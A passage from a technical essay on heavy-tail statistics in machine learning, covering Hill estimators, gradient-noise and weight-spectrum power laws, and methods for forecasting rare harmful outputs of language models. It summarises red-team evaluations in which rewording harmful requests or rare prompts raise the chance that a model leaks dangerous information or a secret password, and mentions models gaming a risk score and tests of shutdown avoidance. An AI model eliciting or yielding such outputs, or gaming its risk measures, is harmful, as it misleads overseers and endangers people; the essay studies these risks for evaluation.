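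More fundamentally, we can't tell from the data whether the power law continues. Suppose that the scores follow a Pareto tail with γ = 0.5 up to the 1-in-30,000 level, about 17 times the threshold, and a different power law beyond it. The 1-in-a-million score is 42 times the threshold if γ is 0.25 beyond that level, and 577 times if γ is 1. By the argument of Gösgens and colleagues, at least 90% of samples of 3,000 contain no score from the changed part, and in those samples the scores, the Hill plot and the forecast would be the same in both cases.

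The range calculated from the gamma interval does not include this uncertainty. For example, the log-normal distribution with σ = 1.48, which gives the same average H as the risk scores, stays inside the Pareto range at the 1-in-a-million level. But its 1-in-a-billion level is 229 times the threshold, below the Pareto range of 330 to 154,000 times.

We can test the extrapolation only within the range of the data. For example, we could draw 300 of the 3,000 scores at random, use them to forecast the 1-in-3,000 level and compare the forecast with the largest of all 3,000 scores. This would test a forecast of a level ten times rarer than 1 in n (here n = 300), but only roughly, because with γ = 0.5 the largest score can easily be anywhere from half to six times the true level. To extrapolate beyond the largest score, we need a reason from outside the sample to expect the power law to continue,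 such as knowledge of the process that produces the extreme values.

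## Have Hill-type fits produced false power laws in machine learning?

Machine learning researchers usually estimate tail indices to describe how a neural network trains, and rarely to forecast extreme values. Some of the power laws they report are probably false. In the best-known case, the error came from pooling values with very unequal spreads, and the estimator was not Hill's. Hill's formula matters more in research on network weights, where a common choice of k, the number of top values used, makes even random matrices look heavy-tailed.

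### The claim about gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, using the gradient to find the direction that reduces the error fastest. To save time, it computes the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Gradient noise is the difference between this gradient and the gradient for the full training set.

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the gradient noise in training has infinite variance. They modelled the noise in every parameter with the same symmetric stable law, whose tail exponent α is below 2. If they are right, training should make occasional large jumps, and so leave narrow minima quickly, however deep, and stay longer in wide ones. Many researchers believe wide minima give better results on new data.

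They avoided the Hill estimator because it can fail on stable laws, and used one published in 2015 specifically for these laws. The sum of m independent values from a symmetric stable law has the same distribution as m^(1/α) times a single value. It follows that

(log m)/α = average of log|sum of m values| − average of log|single value|.

Şimşekli and colleagues put the noise from all parameters and batches into one list and applied this formula. With batches of 500 CIFAR-10 images, α was between 1.1 and 1.2 for fully connected networks. For larger convolutional networks, it settled between 1.0 and 1.1. Changing the batch size made little difference.

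The formula assumes that every value in the list comes from the same stable law. Suppose instead that the noise in each parameter is independent and exactly normal, but its standard deviation is 100 times larger in a randomly scattered tenth of the parameters than in the rest. The formula then gives

1/α = 1/2 + log(R/G)/log m,

where R is the root mean square of the standard deviations and G is their geometric mean. With m = 10,000, the estimated α is 1.21, although the variance is finite and the tail falls faster than any power law.

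Larger batches would shrink all these standard deviations by the same factor, leaving R/G unchanged. Unequal normal noise could therefore explain why batch size made so little difference. Stable noise would also explain it, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

The Hill estimator can produce the same error if k is too large. On this mixture of normal distributions, 1/H averages about 0.35 using the largest 10% of absolute values and 4.7 using the largest 1%.

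### Measuring the noise across batches

We have to compare a parameter's noise across many batches to find out how batch sampling affects it. In *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019) drew 1,000 batches at regular points in training, projected the noise onto 1,000 random directions, and tested whether each projection was normal. With batches of 4,096, the noise in a ResNet18 image classifier looked normal throughout training. With batches of 256 it looked normal only early in training, and with batches of 32 it did not look normal at any point.

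A sum of stable values is also stable, so if the noise were stable at a batch size of 32, it should be stable at 4,096 too. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore consider a stable law unlikely even for the small batches. However, a random projection averages over all parameters, which by itself brings the result closer to normal, so the tests could miss finite-variance noise with heavy tails in a few parameters.

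Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, reproduced both results on one small network. The noise looked stable when they pooled it across parameters and approximately normal when they compared batches, at least for batches larger than 16. They also argue that a normal approximation is reasonable because gradient noise is finite in practice. This argument is weaker because noise with a finite but very large bound can still need large batches before its average looks normal. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) similarly argues that the variance is finite and that the noise looks non-normal because the central limit theorem takes effect slowly.

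Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) later ran formal tests in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*. They held the parameters of a small network fixed and computed its gradient on 5,000 batches. On CIFAR-10, for 81.8% of the batches, they could not reject a power law for the gradient values across the network's 62,006 parameters. When they instead tested each parameter's gradient values across the batches, they rejected a power law for every parameter and could not reject a normal distribution for 66.8% of them.

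These percentages partly reflect the choice of k. Xie and colleagues fitted the power law to the largest 1,000 values in each case, using a formula equivalent to 1 + 1/H. Those 1,000 values were 1.6% of the parameters but 20% of the batches. In Weron's simulation of a stable law with α = 1.8, the correct exponent appeared only in about the top 0.5% of values, so a test on the top 20% could reject a power law that holds further out in the tail.

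The evidence for normal noise is also incomplete. Each normality test used only 100 randomly chosen values, and about 95% of parameters should have passed if their noise were normal. About 93% passed for ResNet18. For the small network on another image dataset, the pass rate rose from 12.6% with one example per batch to 75.5% with 1,000.

### Later replies

Battash and Lindenbaum (2023), in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, defended stable laws but gave each parameter its own α. They fitted three models to the noise in 150 randomly chosen parameters of each network, with batches of 400. The table gives the average squared fitting error, multiplied by ten.

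| Network | Normal | Stable, one shared α | Stable, separate α |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| ResNet34 | 1.58 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| ResNet50 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 0.99 |

The shared α fits worse than a normal distribution in all three networks, which supports the objection to pooling. The better fit with separate values is weaker evidence for infinite variance, because the normal distribution is the stable law with α = 2 and a more flexible stable fit should do at least as well on any data. A fit to the whole distribution also depends mostly on its centre, where most values lie.

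The 2019 estimator is still in use. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) applies it to a small language model and adds plots for individual parameters. These plots show more extreme noise than a normal distribution would produce, which partly answers the objection to pooling, but noise can have heavier tails than a normal distribution without following a power law. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) reports noise consistent with an index of about 1.5 for a language model with 70 million parameters.

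Another recent comparison assumes infinite variance. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the size of the noise across batches of four examples and fits a distribution in which the squared size has an infinite mean for every permitted parameter value. It then compares the histograms only within the range it kept for the real data, so a good match is not evidence about the tail beyond that range.

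Training methods designed for heavy-tailed noise do not depend on the answer to this question. In *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Zhang and Lin (2026) assume only that the noise has a finite moment of some order p, where 1 < p ≤ 2. Noise with finite variance satisfies this assumption, as do many power laws, so their guarantees could hold even if the noise has no power-law tail.

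### Heavy tails in network weights

A neural network layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squares of the factors by which the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney fitted power laws to the largest eigenvalues and developed a theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization, that relates the exponent to how well a layer has trained.

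In this theory, α is the exponent of the density, so α = 1 + 1/γ. *SETOL* (2025) calls a layer heavy-tailed if α is between 2 and 6 (γ between 0.2 and 1), and very heavy-tailed if α is between 1 and 2. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) puts the practical optimum close to 2. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) links lower values to possible overfitting, where the network fits its training data too closely and does worse on new data.

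Martin and Mahoney's software, WeightWatcher, uses the distance rule of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman to choose where the tail starts. Several later methods instead apply Hill's formula to each layer with a fixed k. TempBalance (2023) uses the result to set learning rates, which control the size of training steps, and AlphaPruning (2024) uses it to decide how many weights to remove. Both reportedly set k to half the number of eigenvalues. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) also uses the Hill estimator, and gives lower learning rates to layers with heavier tails.

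Half the eigenvalues is far too many for estimating a tail. We can see the effect of this k by applying the formula to large, untrained matrices of independent normal weights. Their eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has a finite upper limit and an extreme value index of −2/3.

| Shape of the random matrix | α from the top half | α from the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 2.1 | 10.4 |
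| Four times as many rows as columns | 3.5 | 17 |

When k is set to half the number of eigenvalues, both untrained matrices fall into the heavy-tailed class, and the square one is close to the supposed optimum. An α of 2 from the top half is therefore not evidence of a power law, or even of training. The estimated α also depends on the shape of the matrix. Many language models contain both square and four-to-one matrices, so ranking their layers by α partly ranks them by shape unless the method corrects for it.

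### A useful ranking does not require a power law

The Hill estimate may still be useful for comparing layers of the same shape. When k is half the number of eigenvalues, H is the average logarithm of the ratio of each larger eigenvalue to the median. It increases when training makes a few directions much stronger than the rest, whether or not the tail is Pareto.

In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney (2026), acknowledge that heavy-tail measures predict model quality well but lack a rigorous statistical justification. They describe the theory's tails as either power laws or power laws multiplied by an exponential cutoff. The second kind has an extreme value index of zero.

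They derive another measure from the weights of the final layer alone. With its tuning constant at the best value, it equals a constant plus

½·log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues).

This measure requires no tail fit and no choice of k. It correlated strongly with quality in image classifiers and in the Pythia and Qwen3.5 families of language models. This suggests that the spread of the eigenvalues can be informative without a power law, but it does not show that the Hill-based methods work for the same reason.

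Claims about the cause of heavy tails need evidence beyond the Hill exponent, because many processes can produce the same value. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) notes that researchers often interpret a low exponent as a sign of self-organized criticality, in which a system moves by itself towards the boundary between order and chaos. The exponent alone cannot establish this. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) says that the cause of heavy tails in trained networks is not fully understood.

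The usual standard errors do not apply here either, because the eigenvalues of one matrix are not independent draws. Eigenvalues of a random matrix tend to repel one another, so formulas such as γ/√k can overstate the random variation in H.

### The dispute over scale-free networks

Network scientists had a similar argument about how many real networks are scale-free, meaning that the number of connections a node has, called its degree, follows a power law. The density exponent is often said to lie between 2 and 3, which corresponds to γ between 0.5 and 1.

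In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested whether the degree distributions of networks follow power laws. They fitted a power law to the upper part of each distribution, checked whether the fit was plausible, and compared it with alternatives such as the log-normal. Only 4% of the networks met their strongest criteria for being scale-free, and 52% met only the weakest.

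Voitalov and colleagues reached a different conclusion by asking whether the tails were regularly varying. They point out that preferential attachment, a basic model of scale-free networks in which new nodes tend to connect to well-connected ones, does not produce a pure power law either. Their cutoff of γ = 1/4 corresponds to a density exponent of 5.

The definition matters more as the sample grows. The earlier distribution with exceedance probability 1/(1 + x²) is regularly varying with γ = 0.5, but its top 10% differs from the best-fitting Pareto distribution by at most about 0.009 in cumulative probability. With the top 300 of 3,000 values, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects differences above roughly 0.08, so it would usually accept a pure power law. With the top 100,000 of a million values, the threshold falls to roughly 0.004, and the test would usually reject a pure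 power law.

Regular variation avoids this problem, but no finite sample can establish it, and log-normal data can pass the cutoff. The two groups tested different claims, so their percentages do not directly contradict each other.

Whether a network seems to follow a power law can also depend on which quantity is measured. *Scale-Free Networks beyond Power-Law Degree Distribution* (2023) states that a finite network can only be approximately scale-free, and studies a quantity based on the degrees at the two ends of each link. In real networks, this quantity appears to follow a power law more closely than degree does.

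### What a heavy-tail claim should report

These disputes suggest several checks:

1. **The definition.** State whether the claim is a pure power law above a threshold, a regularly varying tail, or only a tail heavier than normal. Give the formula for the exponent as well, since α = 1.5 means γ = 2/3 for the stable laws in the gradient-noise papers and γ = 2 in the work on weights.
2. **The observations.** Explain whether the values come from different parameters, batches or eigenvalues, and how they depend on one another. Before pooling noise from different parameters, divide it by each parameter's standard deviation and see whether the heavy tail remains.
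3. **The range.** Report n, k and the rule for choosing k, and show the estimates for other values of k. Also report the ratio of the largest value to the threshold. In the top half of the eigenvalues of a square random matrix, this ratio is only about 6, which is a short range for judging a power law.
4. **A control without a power law.** Run the same analysis on normal noise with the observed standard deviations, or on a weight matrix whose entries have been shuffled. If the exponent barely changes, it is not evidence for the claimed effect.
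5. **Other distributions.** Compare the power law with a log-normal and with a power law that has a cutoff, and say so if the data cannot distinguish them.
6. **Predictions on new models.** If the claim is that the exponent ranks layers or networks, test the ranking on models that played no part in developing it. Compare it with a simpler measure of spread, such as the ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean.

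## Can the top risk scores of a language model be forecast this way?

Jones and colleagues tested language models on 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the risk of the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000. About 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. They fit a straight line instead of using Hill's formula, but on a suitable scale the line describes a Pareto tail, so the Hill estimator can produce the same kind of forecast. Neither method can forecast the risk from a dangerous kind of query that is missing from the test set.

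### The Gumbel-tail method

A single model output either shows an unwanted behaviour or doesn't, so if 1,000 queries produce no failures, we can't tell from the outputs alone which queries came close. We can identify them by each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the query produces the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues convert p into an elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.3 when p is 0.000045, 0 when p is 0.37 and 4.6 when p is 0.99. Their Gumbel-tail method assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of the exceedance probability is a straight line in ψ:

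log P(ψ > s) = a·s + b, with a below zero.

The forecast takes three steps:

1. Sort the m test queries by ψ, and give the ith highest score an estimated exceedance probability of about i/m.
2. Fit a and b to the ten highest scores by least squares.
3. To forecast the highest score among n queries, find the score at which the line reaches a probability of 1/n, and convert it back to p.

The method is named after the Gumbel family of limits for maxima. The reason to expect this family is an analogy with the scaling laws of training, in which a language model's average loss falls as a power of the compute or data used. Searching n queries for the highest p is also a kind of optimization, so −log p for the best query might fall as a power of n. This is plausible but has not been derived. Even a Gumbel limit does not guarantee a straight line within the data. For example, normally distributed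 scores have a Gumbel limit, but their log exceedance probability keeps bending downwards.

### Equivalence to a Pareto tail

Let V = 1/(−log p), so that ψ = log V. The straight line then becomes

P(V > v) = e^b·v^a,

which is a Pareto tail with γ = −1/a. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of V(i)/V(k+1), and each of these is a difference between two values of ψ. On this scale, therefore,

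H = (average of the k highest values of ψ) − (the next highest value of ψ).

V approaches 0 as p does, so it also has a natural zero, and we don't have to choose one as we would for a reward model's scores.

The six invented values used earlier, divided by 100, can serve as values of V:

| V | −log p | p | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.135 | −0.69 |
| 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.0067 | −1.61 |
| 0.18 | 5.56 | 0.0039 | −1.71 |
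| 0.12 | 8.33 | 0.00024 | −2.12 |
| 0.11 | 9.09 | 0.00011 | −2.21 |
| 0.10 | 10.00 | 0.000045 | −2.30 |

The five highest values of ψ average −1.67, which is 0.63 above the sixth. This is the same H as before.

To forecast a query that is d times rarer than the threshold, the Weissman formula multiplies the threshold value of V by d^H. If L is the value of −log p at the threshold, this gives

forecast p = exp(−L/d^H).

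If the six values come from 100 queries, the 1-in-1,000 query has d = 50 and a forecast p of 0.43.

### One tail on three scales

The extreme value index of the same tail depends on whether it is expressed in V, ψ or p. V has a Pareto tail, so its index is γ, while ψ has an exponential tail, so its index is 0.

For p, the index depends on how the probability falls as p approaches its upper limit of 1. When p is close to 1, −log p is close to 1 − p, so p exceeds 1 − s roughly when V exceeds 1/s. It follows that

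P(p > 1 − s) ≈ e^b·s^(1/γ) for small s.

A tail that approaches a finite limit in this way has an index of −γ. For example, if p is uniformly distributed just below 1, this probability is proportional to s, so γ = 1 and the index for p is −1, as in the earlier table of three kinds of tail.

The index for p describes only the region near 1, which may be far beyond the test data. Suppose γ = 0.5 and −log p is 10 at the threshold, so p is 0.000045 there. A query 100 times rarer has p = 0.37, about 8,000 times as high, so p alone would seem to have an extremely heavy tail. Hill's formula applied directly to p would give 3.3 on average, and extending that tail would give the rarer query an impossible probability of about 210.

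Hill's formula does not work on ψ either, because ψ is negative whenever p is below 0.37, and for higher scores the formula would fit a power law to an exponential tail. We have to convert the probabilities to V first.

### A forecast from ten scores

Suppose the ten highest of 1,000 scores give H = 0.5, and −log p is 10 at the threshold. With k = 10, the gamma interval for γ runs from 0.29 to 1.04. The table shows the forecasts for these values of γ.

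| Target | d | Forecast p | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.006 to 0.40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.07 to 0.92 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.27 to 0.993 |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.51 to 0.9993 |

With ten scores, we cannot tell whether the model would fail 7% or 92% of the time on the 1-in-10,000 query. The last range looks narrower only because p cannot exceed 1. The chance that the model does not fail, 1 − p, could still be anywhere from 0.0007 to 0.49.

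Because the line rises, the forecast p also approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, so the method can never forecast that a behaviour will stay rare for every query. If a safeguard kept p below 0.1 for every query, the forecast of 0.37 would be too high. The error may not be visible in the data, because even without the safeguard, about 58% of samples from this tail would have no score above 0.1 among the top ten.

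### How accurate the published forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models and their two base versions on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. In most of the tests, p was the probability of one specific output. They could compute this without sampling, so the scores had no counting noise, but p did not include the many other ways a model could word the same information.

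The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the highest p were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average and were too low in 34% of cases. The comparison method, which fits a normal distribution to all the values of ψ, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average, and its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases.

If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude and the 72% of forecasts within a factor of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. Errors this large are easy to make when p is tiny. A forecast of ψ that is 0.5 too high makes −log p about 39% too small. When −log p is 50, this raises the forecast p by more than eight orders of magnitude, but when p is 0.37, the forecast rises only to 0.55. The average absolute errors in p were below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were very small.

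For a target of 10,000 queries, the average error of the Gumbel-tail method fell from 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000, while that of the comparison method fell only from 2.10 to 2.03. The Gumbel-tail method had no advantage with 100 test queries, perhaps because the ten highest scores are then the top 10% of the sample, which is not far enough into the tail. The results for the largest targets are less certain, because 100,000 queries contain only one non-overlapping pair of test and deployment sets when the target is 50,000 or more.

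These results do not show that V has a Pareto tail instead of a log-normal one. If ψ is normal, V is log-normal, so the two models being compared are hard to tell apart in the tail. The fits also used different data: the normal fit used all the scores, while the line used only the top ten. The line may have done better only because it ignored the centre of the distribution. A log-normal fitted to the top scores alone could give similar forecasts. For example, the log-normal with σ = 1.48, which matches H = 0.5 at the top 1%, puts the 1-in-10,000 query at p = 0.28 instead of 0.37.

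The Gumbel-tail method had a larger advantage in forecasting how many queries would have a p above a fixed level, such as 0.5, that hardly any test query exceeded. Its average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the normal fit. A moderate error in the forecast level can cause a much larger error in the forecast frequency.

A deployment can also fail without any single high-risk query. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts of this aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude with the Gumbel-tail method and 2.5 with the normal fit.

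In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated p by sampling many outputs and checking each for useful information. Their average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted in 75% of cases that the highest p would exceed 0.5. They also gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model). The average error in p was 0.05 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the normal fit. When no test prompt had a p above 0.5, which is when a forecast is most useful, the errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18.

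In all these tests, the test and deployment queries came from the same source, and no deployment set was more than about a thousand times larger than its test set. Real deployments can be much larger, and users may change their queries in response to the model.

### Least squares or Hill?

For large k, the least-squares estimate of γ is approximately a weighted average of the scaled spacings, where the jth spacing has weight −log(j/k). These weights average 1, so the estimate is centred on γ for a Pareto tail. Because the squared weights average 2, the variance is about 2γ²/k, twice that of the Hill estimator, which weights every spacing equally.

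Least squares gives more weight to the highest scores, so it has less bias when the tail is only roughly Pareto. Its bias is about A(n/k)/(1 − ρ)², compared with A(n/k)/(1 − ρ) for the Hill estimator. But using fewer values in the Hill estimator gives the same benefit. When ρ = −1, a Hill estimate from k/2 values has the same variance and bias as a least-squares estimate from k.

The top score clearly affects the fit to the six invented values. The least-squares line through all six points gives γ = 0.92, while Hill's formula gives 0.63. For the 1-in-1,000 query, the line forecasts a p of 0.77 instead of 0.43.

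With few scores, the line also tends to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace this to two choices:

- **The estimated exceedance probabilities.** The usual estimate for the ith highest of m scores, i/(m+1), is right on average, but its logarithm is not. On the logarithmic scale, it places the top scores closer together than they are on average, so the fitted scores rise too quickly.
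- **The direction of the regression.** Jones and colleagues predict log exceedance probabilities from scores and then solve the line for the score. This gives a faster rise in ψ than predicting the scores from the log probabilities.

If the tail in ψ is exactly exponential, and we use ten scores to forecast for 100 times as many deployment queries as test queries, the forecast is too high on average. The average forecast equals the highest score we would expect from 4.6 times that many deployment queries. This agrees with the results above, where only 34% of forecasts were too low. The overestimate grows with the length of the forecast, as Jones and colleagues also noticed in a separate experiment.

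Better estimates of the exceedance probabilities reduce the problem. In 2011, Xavier Gabaix and Rustam Ibragimov recommended subtracting one half from each rank, which puts the scores close to their average positions. Schwarzer and Niekum derive, for any given k, positions that remove the average error. They also prove that no single set of positions does this for every k when the regression runs in the direction Jones and colleagues used.

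For ten scores from a test set of 44 and a deployment set of 891, they calculate a mean squared error in ψ of 10.4γ² for the original line, about 7γ² after the correction, and 5.5γ² for the best unbiased forecast. The best unbiased forecast starts from the tenth highest score and adds a multiple of the average amount by which the top nine exceed it. That average is the Hill estimate for V with k = 9, although they do not call it that. About 1.6γ² of the error in each case comes from the randomness of the highest deployment score, which no forecast can remove.

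### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the forecast into three terms and a remainder that is small for many tails:

forecast − highest deployment score ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The rank term is the error that remains when the tail is exactly exponential in ψ. It comes from the randomness of the top scores and from how we fit the line. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a factor of γ.

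The curvature term appears when the tail departs from a power law, which also biases the Hill estimator. The forecast is too high if ψ rises more and more slowly as queries get rarer, as in the earlier Burr example, and too low if ψ rises faster and faster, as in the earlier mixture of two Pareto distributions.

The occupancy term is positive when the deployment set contains a rare, high-risk kind of query that the test set lacks. It can only make the forecast too low.

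With ten scores, the rank term usually pushes the forecast upwards, so forecasts that are consistently too low point to one of the other two terms. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They defined p as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

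They illustrate the problem with one set of prompts, chosen for its large error. The test set had 250 prompts and the deployment set had 2,050, and they fitted the line to the top 50 scores. The highest p in deployment was 0.032, but the forecast was about 0.0005, which is 1.8 orders of magnitude lower. The deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set, so even a short extrapolation can be far off.

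In contrast, most of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too high. This may be because they generated all the queries about a substance in the same way, while the WildChat prompts come from many people and cover many topics. A varied collection is more likely to contain rare kinds of prompt that a small test set misses.

### Kinds of input that the test set lacks

Suppose that a dangerous kind of query makes up a fraction q of all queries. The chance that a test set of m queries contains none of them but a deployment of n queries contains at least one is approximately

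e^(−mq)·(1 − e^(−nq)).

For the 3,000 risk scores and a deployment of a million queries, this probability is 5% if the fraction is 1 in 1,000, 74% if it is 1 in 10,000 and 97% if it is 1 in 100,000. The test can therefore easily miss a kind of query that is almost certain to appear in deployment.

If the test sample is missing the kind of query that produces the highest scores, no choice of k fixes the forecast. The top 10, the top 30 and all 3,000 scores come from other kinds of query, so a bias correction based on them can't account for the missing kind. The Hill plot can still be flat and the confidence interval narrow, because both describe only the tail of the queries we tested.

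A few examples in the test set may not be enough either. If the dangerous kind contributes one or two of the top ten scores, the slope depends heavily on how many of its examples happened to be included. The top k scores describe the tail of the dangerous kind reliably only if the test set contains many more than k examples of it. With k = 30, the dangerous kind would have to make up well over 1% of the 3,000 queries.

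If we can name the dangerous kinds of input in advance, we can test each kind separately and combine the forecasts using an estimate of how common each one is. This does not help with kinds that nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare inputs, no method can forecast the rare-input scores from common inputs alone.

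### Changing the model instead of the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model so that its scores follow the line more closely. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. Their main method blocks the parts of each adjustment that would raise a risk score, to help keep the model from becoming riskier.

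In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret while prompts tried to extract it. A more effective kind of prompt made up only 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 for passwords the model had not seen in training. Correcting the forecasts with a fixed shift and scale reduced the error by a factor of less than six. Such a correction can remove an average error, but it can't predict which deployment sets contain the rare prompts or how high their scores will be.

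A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 sets of prompts held out from training.

Training against a risk score can make the score less meaningful. For example, a model could lower its score by revealing the password later in its answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer answers from models with 4 billion parameters. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. But they trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters. The method also needs a large set of inputs that includes rare kinds of input. It can help when future test sets are too small to include a known danger, but there is less reason to expect it to help with an unknown one.

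### Rewording and unseen queries

Different wordings of the same kind of query can also carry very different risks. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability that a request produces any harmful answer, rather than one specific output. They used importance sampling, a standard method for rare events, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting for similar accuracy.

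They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one example, the estimated probability for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.4 in 10 million for the original request and 1.4 in 1,000 for the riskiest rewording.

Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording, so Angell and colleagues drew new samples for 100 of the requests. In 100 attempts at each prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the riskiest rewordings. Noise in the first estimates therefore cannot explain most of the difference.

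The change is smaller on the ψ scale. In the example above, −log p falls from 15.8 to 6.6, so ψ rises by about 0.88. With γ = 0.5, a query about six times rarer would score higher by the same amount. A test set with one wording for each request can still miss the riskiest wording of a request it contains, so the test wordings should be as varied as those in deployment.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk from unseen queries. If F(t) is the probability that a random query has a p of at most t, then

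P(the highest p among n queries exceeds t) = 1 − F(t)^n.

They estimated F directly from 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests and compared the result with the other 70%. The forecasts were close to the observed risk, but this was an easier test than those of Jones and colleagues, because the second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. They also fitted no tail, so for any t above the highest p in the first set, the estimated F(t) is 1 and the forecast risk is zero however many queries follow.

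The split makes the test even easier. If Angell and colleagues assigned individual rewordings to the two sets at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request had rewordings in both, so the forecasts were for new wordings of familiar requests. Testing forecasts for new requests would require keeping all 25 rewordings of each request in the same set.
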